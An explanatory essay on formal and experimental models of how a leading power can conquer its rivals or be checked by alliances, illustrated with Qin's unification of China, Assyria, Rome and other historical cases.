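War is called "rich rewarding" if fighting increases the richer side's expected resources, and "poor rewarding" if it increases the poorer side's. With Tullock's formula, war is rich rewarding when γ is above 1 and poor rewarding when γ is below 1. A leader with 3 units that attacks a rival with 1 ends up with either 4 units or nothing. If γ is 2, the leader ends up with 3.6 units on average, more than it started with. If γ is 0.5, it ends up with about 2.5 on average, and the rival's average rises from 1 to about 1.5.

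The value of γ also affects whom to attack and when. In rich-rewarding war, a ruler who can reach everybody should start with the weakest rival, because easy victories build strength for the hard ones. The ruler should also attack early, since two rivals left alone may fight each other, and the combined kingdom would be harder to beat than the two in succession. In poor-rewarding war, the ruler should instead start with the strongest rival and wait before attacking. Geography can change the order, because a ruler sometimes does better to attack a strong neighbour first to reach a weak kingdom behind it.

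Dziubiński and colleagues prove that if war is rich-rewarding and every kingdom can be reached from every other, directly or through other kingdoms, the fighting continues until one ruler owns everything. The richest ruler can always find an order of attack in which they are stronger than each victim in turn. That ruler therefore expects to gain from every fight and wants to continue to the end. The weaker rulers foresee that they will have to fight eventually and that their opponents will only get bigger, so even the poorest does best to attack at once.

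This result is less encouraging for the leader than it sounds, because the last ruler need not be the actor who started strongest. In our example with γ equal to 2, if one of the small rivals moves first and attacks the other eight before turning on the leader, it has a 28 percent chance of ending up with everything, although it started with a third of the leader's resources. The first mover is chosen at random, so the leader has only a one in ten chance of going first.

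In another version of the model, a ruler can make only one attack before somebody else gets a turn. In the computed examples where war rewards the rich, still only one ruler remained at the end. When γ was 8, the richest kingdom did much better under this rule than when a single ruler could attack everyone in one go.

### When the kingdoms stay at peace

Peace is possible when war is poor-rewarding, meaning that a poor ruler gains from fighting a rich one. Each poor ruler would gain more by waiting until others had fought and the winners had more to take. The rulers may also fear that a single war would start a fight to the finish, and if none of them expects to profit from that, none will start a war.

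This kind of peace depends on the kingdoms being fairly equal. Dziubiński and colleagues computed the outcome for thousands of random maps of ten kingdoms and found peace more often when the kingdoms had similar resources. If one ruler is rich enough, rivals attack to take those resources, and the fighting again continues until one ruler is left. So when γ is low, a large lead can endanger the ruler who holds it.

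Even then, peace depends on the loser of a war losing everything. In an earlier version of the paper, Dziubiński and colleagues let the winner take one province at a time. Land could then pass back and forth for a long time, but if all the kingdoms bordered one another, a single ruler eventually owned everything, whatever the value of γ.

The destruction caused by war is a stronger restraint. So far we have assumed that the winner captures the loser's resources intact, but real wars destroy much of what they are fought over. In our example with γ equal to 2, the leader has no reason to attack even its first rival if each war destroys more than a sixth of what the two sides own. If wars destroy more than half, no one in the model ever gains by attacking. The paper mentions nuclear weapons as a case where the losses could be especially high.

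When war destroys a moderate share of resources, a rich ruler will leave very poor neighbours alone, because they have too little to make up for the losses, and will not attack near equals, because the risk is too great. A poor kingdom between two rich ones can therefore protect them from each other. In one of the paper's examples, three kingdoms lie in a row, and the outer two have 10 and 9 units. War destroys a fifth of the resources involved, and γ is 16. If the middle kingdom has less than about 1.8 units, all three remain at peace. If it has more, somebody attacks. If the outer two shared a border, the richer one would attack the other immediately.

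Geography also affects which rulers can expand. A fairly rich ruler surrounded by richer ones has nowhere to expand, while a poorer ruler with weak neighbours may grow by absorbing them. An empire also stops growing where its connections to other kingdoms end. These connections need not be land borders, since better ships or weapons can bring distant kingdoms within reach.

### What if the rulers can form alliances?

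The basic model assumes that every victim fights alone, a large assumption for a theory of how one ruler defeats all the others. Dziubiński and colleagues relax it in a short extension that lets the other rulers form an alliance when one ruler gets the chance to attack. The allies can use their pooled resources to defend any member.

If anyone may join and γ is very large, a ruler will attack only when it has more resources than all the others combined. One ruler therefore takes over only if somebody starts with more than half of all resources. Our leader, with 3 units out of 12, would not attack. Forethought found the same threshold of one half for a country trying to outgrow a world that trades as a bloc.

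So most of the original result disappears if rivals can form reliable alliances without difficulty. A leader with a quarter of the world's resources can then no longer build an empire by attacking its rivals in a clever order. But alliances have practical limits, and some of these allow a smaller leader to take control.

Geography can limit the size of an alliance. Suppose allies can help each other only if their territories connect without crossing the leader's. If our nine rivals live in three groups of three, and each group can reach the others only through the leader's land, no alliance can have more than 3 units. A leader with slightly more than 3 can then defeat the groups one at a time. The paper gives a similar example of kingdoms in a row, where a central ruler with about a third of all resources can conquer both sides.

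Allies may also be busy elsewhere. In *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments*, Li, Morse and colleagues (2017) model states that divide their power among several friends and enemies. In one example, a country with 6 units of power faces an enemy with 9. The country has a friend with 3 units, just enough to save it, but the friend needs all 3 against an enemy of its own. Adding up the alliance's resources would miss this. They also prove that a country always survives if it is at least as powerful as all its enemies combined, so a leader with half of the total power is safe even if it can't conquer anyone.

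Rivals can sometimes help each other without fighting side by side. *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* (Díaz-García, Bullo and Marden, 2024) studies players who divide fixed budgets among several contests. In one example, two players with budgets of 6 and 1 each compete with the same opponent, who also has 6. If the richer player gives 1 unit to the poorer, both do better. The opponent has to move resources to the contest with the poorer player, where the stakes are higher, so the donor faces less opposition.

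All of these models assume that allies keep their promises, although any ally might prefer to let the others fight.

### Lanchester's laws

Tullock's formula gives the chance of winning without describing the fighting. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled how quickly two armies destroy each other.

Suppose two armies, Red and Green, have R and G soldiers left, and each soldier can aim at any enemy. If r and g measure how effective one Red or Green soldier is, the losses follow two equations:

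dR/dt = −gG  and  dG/dt = −rR

Each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. This means rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the higher value of quality times numbers squared wins. This is Lanchester's square law. Numbers are squared because a larger army fires more shots and also has more soldiers to lose before it is beaten.

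Lanchester's linear law applies when soldiers can't concentrate their fire, as in hand-to-hand fighting or when artillery fires blindly into an area. A force's strength is then its quality times its numbers.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows how much the square law rewards fighting enemies separately. Suppose Red has twice as many soldiers as Green, but each Green soldier is three times as effective. If everyone fights at once, Red wins, because 2² is more than 3. But if Green can split Red in half and fight the halves one after the other, Green wins with nearly 60 percent of its army left.

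Under the square law, with soldiers of equal quality, our leader with 3 units has a strength of 3² = 9. The nine rivals, with 1 unit each, have a united strength of 9² = 81, and they would destroy the leader while losing only about half a unit in total. If they come one at a time, their strengths are 1² each and add up to only 9. A leader with slightly more than 3 units will therefore beat all nine, even though it captures nothing and carries its losses from each fight into the next.

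If the leader has only 1 unit, like each of its nine rivals, it must rely on better soldiers or weapons. To beat the nine together, it must be more than 81 times as effective per soldier. To beat them one at a time, it must be more than 9 times as effective. Under the linear law, the threshold is 9 in both cases.

MacKay describes one way a technological leader can avoid the square law. A small force with far better weapons may find targets everywhere, while its many enemies get in one another's way and can't use their full numbers. At least at first, the small force must then exceed the linear law's requirement by a large margin, but may still need much less than the square law requires. But the enemy's numbers may matter later in the battle.

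The laws have a mixed record of fitting real battles. The best-known success is the American invasion of the Pacific island of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a recent analysis in which the square law accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the data. But the linear law accounted for 90 percent, so even a close fit does little to show which law is right. For the 1943 battle of Kursk between German and Soviet forces, researchers could not fit the basic laws to the daily casualties, even when they divided the battle into phases and weighted different kinds of forces differently.

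*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes such failures to the many chance events in combat. MacKay's more practical explanation is that the laws describe constant, blind slaughter, during which nobody keeps accurate records. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of smaller engagements.

He also reports an analysis of a range of battles in which the best exponent for numbers is about 0.7, compared with 1 in the linear law and 2 in the square law. (This happens to match Hwang's figure for the seventeenth century, although the two exponents measure different things.) The table shows how much more effective our leader would have to be under each exponent if it had no advantage in numbers.

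| Exponent for numbers | To beat all nine united | To beat all nine, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 81 times | 9 times |
| 1 (linear law) | 9 times | 9 times |
| 0.7 (range of battles) | 4.7 times | 9 times |

The figure of 81 is close to a worst case for the leader, because it assumes that nine armies can all shoot at the same enemy at once, which is difficult even for one army.

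### How Qin conquered China

We can test these ideas on the kingdom of Qin, a real leader with several rivals. Between 475 and 221 BC, seven major states in China fought one another almost continuously, until Qin, in the far west, conquered the other six. Dziubiński and colleagues use Qin as the main historical case for their model.

For more than a century, armies were relatively small, and wars moved borders without eliminating any of the seven states. After about 360 BC, the minister Shang Yang reorganised Qin by registering all adult men for military service and taxes. The other states were also organised for war, but none went as far as Qin. Wars became much larger, and the losing state became far more likely to be eliminated.

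Dziubiński and colleagues give estimates of the armies late in the period. Qin had about 800,000 soldiers, and its rivals had the following:

| Rival | Estimated army | Conquest complete |
|---|---|---|
| Han | 300,000 | 230 BC |
| Wei | 400,000 | 225 BC |
| Chu | 800,000 | 223 BC |
| Zhao | 500,000 | 222 BC |
| Yan | 300,000 | 222 BC |
| Qi | 600,000 | 221 BC |

The numbers may well be exaggerated, but Tullock's formula depends only on their ratios, so inflating them all by the same factor doesn't change the result. Qin had a little over a fifth of the soldiers. Its army was no larger than Chu's, and the six rivals together had more than three and a half times as many soldiers as Qin.

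For these armies, with γ equal to 2, the formula gives Qin a 7 percent chance against all six rivals united. If Qin fights them one at a time in the order of the table, and absorbs each army it defeats, its chance is 55 percent. Fighting them from weakest to strongest would raise that to 61 percent, and from strongest to weakest would lower it to 40 percent. The order mattered, but far less than the fact that the rivals didn't fight together.

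Qin's order of conquest roughly fits the advice to attack the weakest first. Han was the weakest and fell first. Yan was about as weak but lay far away in the north-east, and Qin had a policy of attacking nearby states while befriending distant ones. The dates in the table don't show the full sequence, since Qin took Zhao's capital in 228 BC, before it conquered Wei, and a remnant of Zhao held out for another six years. Distance explains the order about as well as weakness does, and the paper acknowledges that both played a part.

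Qin first invaded Chu with 200,000 men and lost to an army of around 500,000. In the model, that defeat would have ended Qin. But Qin's registration system let it raise another army quickly, and it won the next year with 600,000 men. A leader that can survive a defeat and try again has a better chance than any of the calculations above suggest.

The model is less convincing about the long stalemate before this. If war was rich-rewarding all along, the seven states should have fought to the finish much sooner. Dziubiński and colleagues attribute the change to the reforms and the new military technology that came with them. That is plausible, but nobody has measured γ for either period, so the case illustrates the theory without really testing it. The model fits the end of Qin's expansion better. The empire stopped at forests in the south, the Tibetan Plateau and deserts in the west, wasteland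 in the north and the Pacific in the east.

Qin's six rivals did form alliances against it. Several of them attacked Qin together in 318 BC and failed. Another coalition defeated a Qin army in 247 BC but broke up before it could make use of the victory, and a last joint attack in 241 BC also failed. The rivals sometimes combined against the wrong state, too. In 284 BC, Yan led a coalition that included Qin and nearly destroyed Qi, then one of the strongest powers in the east.

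Qi recovered its territory but never its former strength, and it stayed out of the final wars while Qin conquered the other five states. By 221 BC Qi had no one left to ally with, and it surrendered.

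## When do weaker rivals unite, and do they stay united?

Qin's six rivals had more than three times as many soldiers as Qin and about a century to unite, but each of their alliances failed or fell apart. Economists generally explain such failures in two ways. Fighting uses up resources, so each member of a coalition would rather leave it to the others. And once the coalition has won, its members no longer share an enemy and may turn on one another.

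### What an alliance costs its members

Free-riding, which means enjoying the results of a joint effort without contributing, also happens in peacetime. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) gives the example of a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that prices rise. A firm outside the cartel gets the higher price without cutting its own output. Jandoc cites a result by the economist Francis Bloch that a cartel's survival depends on how the remaining firms respond when a member leaves. If they carry on with the cartel, every member gains by leaving, so no cartel can last. If they dissolve it, leaving brings no gain, and a cartel of the right size can survive.

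An ally in a war against a leader has to choose whether to keep fighting or desert. If it deserts and the others fight on and win, it is rid of the leader without fighting any further. If the others give up too, it has to face the leader alone.

Free-riding can wipe out the benefit of an alliance. Suppose three equally strong actors compete for a prize, and each chooses how much to spend. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending, as in Tullock's formula with γ equal to 1. If all three fight separately, each does best to spend two ninths of the prize's value. Each wins a third of the time, so its average gain is one ninth of the prize's value after spending.

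Suppose two rivals ally against a third and split the prize if they win. Each ally bears all of its own spending but gets only half the prize. The two therefore spend one ninth of the prize's value between them, while the outsider spends two ninths and wins two thirds of the time. If the allies expect to fight each other over the prize afterwards, they have even less reason to spend, because the second fight will use up half of what they win.

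| | Outsider wins | Each of the other two gains | Outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fight separately | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Two unite and split the prize | 67% | 11% | 44% |
| Two unite, then fight over the prize | 80% | 3% | 64% |

The gains are averages after costs, as a percentage of the prize. Two actors who unite and share peacefully do no better than if they had stayed apart, while the outsider does four times as well. If the two expect to fight each other later, uniting leaves them much worse off than staying apart.

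This is called the alliance puzzle because people do form alliances. In 2009, Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock offered one solution, showing that alliances can benefit their members if each has a limited budget of intermediate size. Roughly, the members must have too little to win alone but enough to win together.

The calculation also assumes that everyone can choose how much to spend. If each actor spends everything it has, free-riding disappears and the decisiveness of the contest matters instead. Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1998 that two of three parties gain from an alliance only if their joint chance of winning is greater than the sum of their separate chances. In Tullock's formula, that requires γ to be above 1.

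Our leader has 3 units and its nine rivals have 1 each. If all ten fight one another at once and γ is 2, the leader has a 50 percent chance of winning, which the rivals can cut to 10 percent by uniting. If γ is 1, the leader's chance is 25 percent whether or not they unite. If γ is 0.5, uniting raises the leader's chance from 16 percent to 37 percent, so the rivals do better by staying separate.

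### Brothers in arms

In experiments, allies free-ride less than the theory predicts, at least while the enemy is still there. *Brothers in Arms* (2010), an early report on one such experiment, found this even though the allies had no contact with each other and would not meet again. But the published version, *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), reported that when an alliance had won and its members had to fight over the spoils, they fought each other harder than strangers did.

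In the early report, people who expected to fight their partners later did not hold back against the enemy, but in the published version they held back more than allies who knew they would share the spoils equally and peacefully. The theory also predicts that they hold back, but the effect may be too small to show up every time.

Allies may also turn on each other when the gains are split unequally. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), allies who had won could share the gains peacefully or fight over them. They were more likely to fight if sharing peacefully would give one more than the other, and expecting that fight made the alliance less successful against the outside enemy. This is a problem for coalitions of states or firms, whose members are rarely equal and don't usually expect equal shares.

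When people can choose whether to join an alliance, those most motivated to fight may stay out. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, gave players in three-person contests this choice. Players with little motivation to fight wanted to join so that they could free-ride on a strongly motivated partner, while strongly motivated players preferred to stand alone. But there was some evidence that players tried harder in an alliance they had chosen. A voluntary coalition may therefore fight harder than its numbers suggest, even if it has too few strong members.

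### A coalition in which no promise binds

Gordon Tullock argued that a junta, a small group that holds power together, always ends in one-person rule because somebody comes to dominate it. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) that this need not happen if the members can foresee it.

In the model, each actor has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members'. Any group with more than half of the total can permanently exclude everyone else. The survivors may then do the same among themselves, because they cannot make binding promises. Once nobody wants to exclude anyone else, the remaining actors divide a prize in proportion to their power. All the actors know one another's power and think the whole process through in advance.

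A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group strong enough to exclude the rest. A single actor is self-enforcing, because there is nobody to exclude. A pair is not self-enforcing, because the stronger partner has more than half of the pair's power and can exclude the weaker one.

Three actors can be safe together, even without trust or goodwill, if each foresees that it might be excluded next. Suppose they have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could exclude the third, but the stronger of the two would then exclude the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, and all three stay.

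If we add a leader with power 10, the total is 22, so a group needs more than 11 to win. The leader can win with any one or two of the others, but it would have more than half of the power in any such group. So no weaker actor can safely join it unless the other two do too. The three weaker actors have a combined power of 12, which is enough to win, and we already know they are safe with one another. So they unite and exclude the leader, although it is twice as strong as any of them.

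The leader fares much better against rivals with powers of 2, 4 and 7. Together they have 13, so they could also defeat a leader with 10. But the actor with 7 would then have more power than the other two combined and would exclude them both. The weaker two foresee this and refuse to unite with it. Instead, the leader and the actors with 4 and 7 form a group that excludes the actor with 2. No member of this group has more than half of its total power.

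The leader has the same power in both cases, and its rivals are slightly stronger in total in the second. The leader is saved in the second case because the other rivals also fear one of the rivals.

When several self-enforcing groups could win, the one with the least power forms. Any two groups that each hold more than half of the total power must share at least one member, and that member gets a larger share of the prize in the weaker group. This gives the other actors a further reason to leave out the strongest one if they can form such a group without it.

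Something like the first case happened in Moscow in 1953. After Stalin died in March, Lavrentiy Beria controlled the security police and seemed the most dangerous of the Soviet leaders. His colleagues arrested him in June, and he was dead by the end of the year. But their coalition did not last. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, who had led the move against Beria, drove Georgy Malenkov and Vyacheslav Molotov from the leadership. They may have misjudged Khrushchev's strength in 1953, or it may have grown afterward, but the model does not account for either possibility.

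### When can the leader join?

The general result is that the strongest actor ends up in the ruling group only if it can win alone or if the group's other members together outweigh it, which makes it a safe partner.

To illustrate, we vary the leader's power against nine rivals with about 1 unit each. The rivals' strengths differ very slightly, so there are no exact ties.

| Leader's units | Leader's share of all power | Who rules |
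|---|---|---|
| just over 3, up to 5 | 25% to 36% | seven rivals, without the leader |
| 5 to 6 | 36% to 40% | the leader and six rivals |
| 6 to 8 | 40% to 47% | the leader and eight rivals |
| 8 to 9 | 47% to 50% | all ten |
| more than 9 | more than 50% | the leader alone |

When the leader has 4 units of power, seven rivals with 7 units defeat the leader and the other two rivals, whose side has 6. If the leader has 5.5 units, that side has 7.5, so seven rivals are no longer enough. Eight or nine rivals could win, but they couldn't stay together afterward, because seven of them would throw out the others. Although the rivals together still have far more power than the leader, no coalition of rivals alone is both strong enough to win and safe for its members.

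So a leader that grows from 4 units to 5.5 can go from none of the prize to nearly half of it, even though it remains much weaker than its rivals combined. It needs allies until it has more than 9 units.

### Why seven out of ten would rule

The number seven follows from a simple argument. Suppose a group consists of actors with nearly equal power:

- A group of two breaks up because one member is slightly stronger than the other.
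- A group of three holds, because any two who excluded the third would then have to face each other.
- Groups of four, five and six break up, because three of their members can exclude the rest and are safe afterwards. In a group of six, it takes the three strongest, who have slightly more than half.
- A group of seven holds. It would take at least four members to exclude the others, and groups of four, five and six aren't safe.

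The next safe size is 15, because seven members are too few to take over a group of 15 and any group of eight to 14 would itself break up. Each safe size is one more than twice the previous one, so the safe sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on. If ten nearly equal actors compete, the smallest safe group that can win has seven members. It will consist of the seven weakest actors, since that group has the least power, and the three strongest will lose everything.

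The exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they depend on whether the actors are exactly equal. If they were, a pair would be safe because neither partner would have more than half, and the series would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In real life, too, a bare majority is rarely the safest size. A coalition sometimes needs extra members so that no smaller group within it can profitably take over.

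In Forethought's study of whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy, in a future where larger economies grow faster. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer that no one forms a bloc.

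Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them, for four reasons. The bloc might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. Its members might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group within the bloc could later use to exclude the rest. They might use AI-based technology to make binding promises never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing.

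In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a bloc of 51 out of 100 nearly equal people would not hold together, because 31 of its members could exclude the other 20 and be safe afterwards. If those 20 could tell who they were, they would refuse to join. A bloc of 63 would hold, because at least 32 members would have to combine to take it over, and no group of between 32 and 62 is safe. The danger of setting a precedent therefore makes the bloc larger, so that 37 people lose out instead of 49, but it need not protect those who remain outside.

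Countries are very unequal, which changes the calculation again. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Suppose the bloc produces 55 percent, including 25 percent from the United States. The United States would then have less than half of the bloc's output and couldn't outgrow its partners alone. But if AI raised its share above half of the bloc's total, the allies would have helped to exclude everyone who might have supported them against it.

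### If the losers can come back

The argument changes if exclusion isn't permanent. Jandoc studies a version of the model in which the losers keep their power and can join a new coalition later. Betrayed members can then look for help outside the coalition. As a result, any winning coalition can form, and the members prefer the one with the least power.

Take the powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10 again. When exclusion was permanent, the actor with 2 could never have trusted the leader not to turn on it. When exclusion is temporary, the actors with 4 and 7 are still around, so the actor with 2 can join them and defeat a leader who betrays it. The weakest actor is now the leader's preferred partner, and the two form the ruling group with a combined power of 12, just over half the total.

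Davidson's series of splits also stops after the first step. If the 49 excluded actors keep their economic weight, 26 of the 51 can't safely break away, because the 25 they abandon could join the 49 to form a group of 74. In his scenario the 49 eventually become irrelevant, but until then every member of the bloc could join them instead.

Jandoc calls coalitions in this version self-enforcing because anyone who breaks one up risks a further change of partners. We could equally say that these coalitions are never settled, since a member who is safe from permanent ruin may still be out of power next year.

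The assumption that promises never bind is just as important. It fits dictatorships best, because no court can make the ruler keep a bargain. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) includes the breakdown of a ruler's supporting coalition among the internal threats to such regimes. The assumption fits relations between states less well, because states can sometimes exchange guarantees, and it fits companies that can sign enforceable contracts least well.

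The model also leaves out the losses and uncertainty of fighting. In it, a group with 51 percent of the power always excludes a group with 49 percent and loses nothing, as if γ were infinite. With a realistic γ, the larger group would have only slightly better than even odds, and it might want extra members to improve them.

### Students who had to guard against betrayal

*An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019) tested the model on 132 students at the University of Hawaii. In each game, three students with powers of 20, 35 and 45 divided a pot of $5. The students played up to 15 games, changing partners and drawing new powers each time. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition, and the others voted on it. If two players excluded the third, the stronger of the two could then exclude the other and take everything.

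Foresighted players should therefore have formed a coalition of all three every time. But at first, one player took the whole pot in more than half of the games. All three shared it in about 30 percent of the earlier paid games, 40 percent of the later ones, and about half by the end of the sessions.

The typical mistake was to gang up on the strongest player. When the player with 20 proposed a coalition to the player with 35 and got it, the two removed the leader, but the player with 35 then took the whole pot 79 percent of the time.

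The students with 35 offered the weakest player a two-person coalition 73 percent of the time, and the weakest player accepted about 40 percent of those offers. At that rate the offer was sensible, because it earned the player with 35 an average of $2.84, compared with $1.80 for proposing that all three share. A few short-sighted players are therefore enough to make betrayal profitable for the others.

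Experience helped. Jandoc and Juarez classified 29 percent of the students as short-sighted in the early games and 19 percent in the later ones. A larger pot may have helped too. In the final game, the three-person coalition formed about 62 percent of the time when the pot was $50 and 40 percent when it was $5 or $20. There were too few sessions to be sure from this comparison alone, but a more detailed statistical analysis also found that a $50 pot made sharing more likely.

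Governments have more at stake than students playing for $5, but they may not be more farsighted, because they can't play a dozen practice games before the one that matters.

### Too strong to be trusted

A second experiment, reported in *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021), changed the rules about promises, with a large effect. The researchers recruited 240 people at Wuhan University in China and put them in groups of four. Three players had 4 votes each, and a strong player had either 7 or 9. Any coalition with more than half of the votes won the prize, so the strong player needed only one partner, and the three weak players could win together without the strong one.

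In some sessions, the players made a binding agreement on how to divide the prize when they formed a coalition. In others, they formed the coalition first and decided the division afterwards, which required more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. Under this second rule, a strong player with 7 votes who paired with a player with 4 held less than two thirds of the votes, so the partner could block an unfair division. A strong player with 9 votes held 9 out of 13 in such a pair, just over two thirds, and could take the whole prize.

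The table shows how often the strong player belonged to the winning coalition.

| When the players divided the prize | Strong player has 7 votes | Strong player has 9 votes |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, by binding agreement | 86% | 95% |
| Afterwards | 93% | 49% |
| Afterwards, but with messages beforehand | 91% | 40% |

When there was no binding agreement, two extra votes reduced the strong player's average share of the prize from 47 percent to 32 percent. With 9 votes, the strong player was also less likely than a weak player to be in the winning coalition.

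The weak players had good reason to be wary of joining the strong player. When the strong player had 9 votes and agreements were not binding, a weak player who was its only partner got 26 percent of the prize on average, while three weak players who united got a third each. But the strong player left its partner with nothing in only 43 percent of these pairs, while a purely self-interested player would have done so every time. This probably explains why some weak players kept taking the risk.

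Strong players often broke their promises about how to divide the prize. Those with 9 votes who mentioned a division in their messages asked for 49 percent on average before the coalition formed, then proposed to take 70 percent afterward. More than half of them proposed a worse deal for their partners than they had first offered.

Ke and colleagues also found that binding agreements mostly helped the strong player find a partner, though we might expect them to help the weak players unite. When the strong player had 9 votes, the three weak players formed the winning coalition about half the time without binding agreements, but only rarely with them. A leader who can credibly promise one rival a fair share therefore has little reason to fear that all the rivals will unite.

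### What helps rivals to unite

Rivals have a stronger reason to fight together when they are defending their independence than when they want to divide the leader's possessions. Suppose nine allies face one opponent in the contest with chosen spending that we used above. If they will split the prize nine ways, each has so little to gain that together they win only 10 percent of the time. But they don't have to divide independence, so victory can be worth as much to each ally as it is to the opponent. In that case, the allies together spend as much as the opponent and win half of the time.

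Free-riding doesn't go away even then. The nine together spend no more than one of them would have spent alone against the same opponent, so each relies on the others to do most of the spending. Extra allies reduce each member's burden without making the coalition stronger, unless the members agree on contributions and can enforce them.

The rivals must also see the threat in time. In our example, the nine nearly equal rivals can safely combine without the leader as long as it has less than about 36 percent of all the power. Above that, they still outweigh the leader but have to share power with it. A leader that wants to avoid being stopped therefore has good reason to look weaker than it is, as Ann did in the three-person duel, until it passes this point.

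Binding commitments help the rivals most when the rivals can make them to one another and the leader can't make them to anyone. The rivals might put their forces under a joint command, for example, or agree on how to divide the spoils before the fighting starts. In Ke and colleagues' alliance experiment, allies who expected to share the spoils equally and peacefully put more into the fight. But if the leader can also offer guarantees, it only has to win over enough rivals to stop the rest.

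Members of a small coalition can watch each other more easily, and each gets a larger share of the reward. But a smaller coalition isn't always safer for its members. Two partners of unequal strength are in more danger from each other than three of roughly equal strength. Adding a fourth member to those three can make them less safe, because any three of the four could then expel the other.

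## How often have states stopped the strongest among them?

Experiments in which students divide a few dollars can show how a coalition forms and why it breaks, but states have more at stake because they can lose their independence. Political scientists have searched about three thousand years of relations between states for a general rule. The best-known candidate is balance-of-power theory, which holds that weaker states combine against the strongest one before it can dominate them all.

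### What the theory predicts

Kenneth Waltz set out the modern version in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after its own survival. States resist one that becomes much stronger than the rest because it might turn on them, whatever it promises. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) quotes Waltz's summary: "In international politics, success leads to failure." States can resist by enlarging their own armies and copying the leader's methods, which Waltz called internal balancing, or by forming alliances, which he called external balancing.

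Waltz argued that in every period, hegemony (one state dominating all the others in its system) would provoke enough resistance to restore a balance. His theory therefore predicts both that the other states will resist and that no state will end up dominating. Both predictions would be wrong if a state came to dominate because its rivals didn't resist, but only the second would be wrong if they resisted and lost.

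Stephen Walt amended the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), after studying alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He concluded that states ally against the most threatening power, which need not be the strongest. How threatening a state looks depends on its resources, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This explains why Western Europe and Japan were allied with the richer United States throughout the Cold War. The Soviet Union was weaker overall, but it was much nearer and had a very large army in the middle of Germany.

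Walt's version fits the Cold War better than Waltz's, but it implies that rivals are less protected from a leading state. If states resist whoever frightens them most, a leader that is distant or seems peaceful can keep growing while they focus on another state. Walt's version is also harder to test, because we tend to judge a state's intentions by what it later did.

For this reason Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested the version about strength. They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check a potential hegemon. They classed a state that joined the strongest power against a hated neighbour as bandwagoning, even if it felt threatened by that neighbour. The rule is strict but sensible, since allying with the leader does nothing to stop it.

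### Systems that ended in empire

Almost all the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe, where the theory itself originated. Kaufman and his co-editors asked historians and political scientists to examine eight other cases, including ancient India, the warring states of China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They repeatedly found that one state came to dominate the others.

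Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, is a typical case. In 853 BC about a dozen kings, led by the king of Damascus, fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria and held it off for some years afterwards. Then the king of Damascus died, the alliance fell apart, and Israel, one of its main members, began paying tribute to Assyria. A century later, Damascus and Israel joined forces again and attacked Judah. The king of Judah asked the Assyrians for help. They destroyed Damascus and then Israel, and Judah became a tributary.

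The Greek cities did better against Persia in 480 and 479 BC, although most of them took no part. The victors' monument lists 31 of the several hundred Greek cities, and Thebes fought for Persia. A coalition can win without including everyone if its members are capable enough and the leading power is fighting far from home.

Kaufman and colleagues point out that balancing against one potential hegemon can make it easier for another to take control. Around 200 BC, the Greek states of Pergamon, Rhodes and Athens asked Rome to intervene against Macedon, the strongest power nearby. Each had good reason to fear Macedon more than Rome, which was across the Adriatic. The Romans defeated Macedon and went home, but they came back several times and controlled Greece by 146 BC.

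The same thing happened in Mexico. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. He recovered because the people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in. When he besieged the capital the next year, he had around 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, who fought, carried supplies and fed the army, while smallpox was killing the defenders. Cortés led in weapons but had very few men of his own, and he got the numbers he needed by joining a conflict already under way. For Tlaxcala, this was a successful coalition against the regional hegemon, but Cortés's allies had no way of knowing how many more Spaniards would follow.

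Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons for such failures besides free-riding. The leader can reward states that stay out of a coalition against it. States often can't tell which of several strong states is the real danger. Copying the leader's reforms hurts powerful people at home. A state that wants a bigger army may have to tax its nobles or arm its peasants, and the nobles may prefer a weak state to a strong one that takes their privileges.

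They also reasoned that hegemony becomes more likely as a leader gets better at governing what it conquers. Assyrian kings had long raided their neighbours and taken tribute, which gave the victims a chance to recover and rebel. In the eighth century BC, the kings began turning defeated kingdoms into provinces with Assyrian governors and deporting people who might resist. Assyria could then use the resources of each conquered kingdom to help conquer the next. In the kingdom model by Dziubiński and colleagues, this corresponds to the winner keeping the loser's resources.

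A state could sometimes achieve hegemony without conquest. Korea and Vietnam sent tribute to Ming China and acknowledged its emperor as their superior, but largely ran their own affairs. When the Ming tried to govern Vietnam directly, from 1407, the Vietnamese fought for twenty years until the Chinese left. They then resumed the tribute, accepting China's higher rank once it no longer tried to control them.

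### Can the theory be saved?

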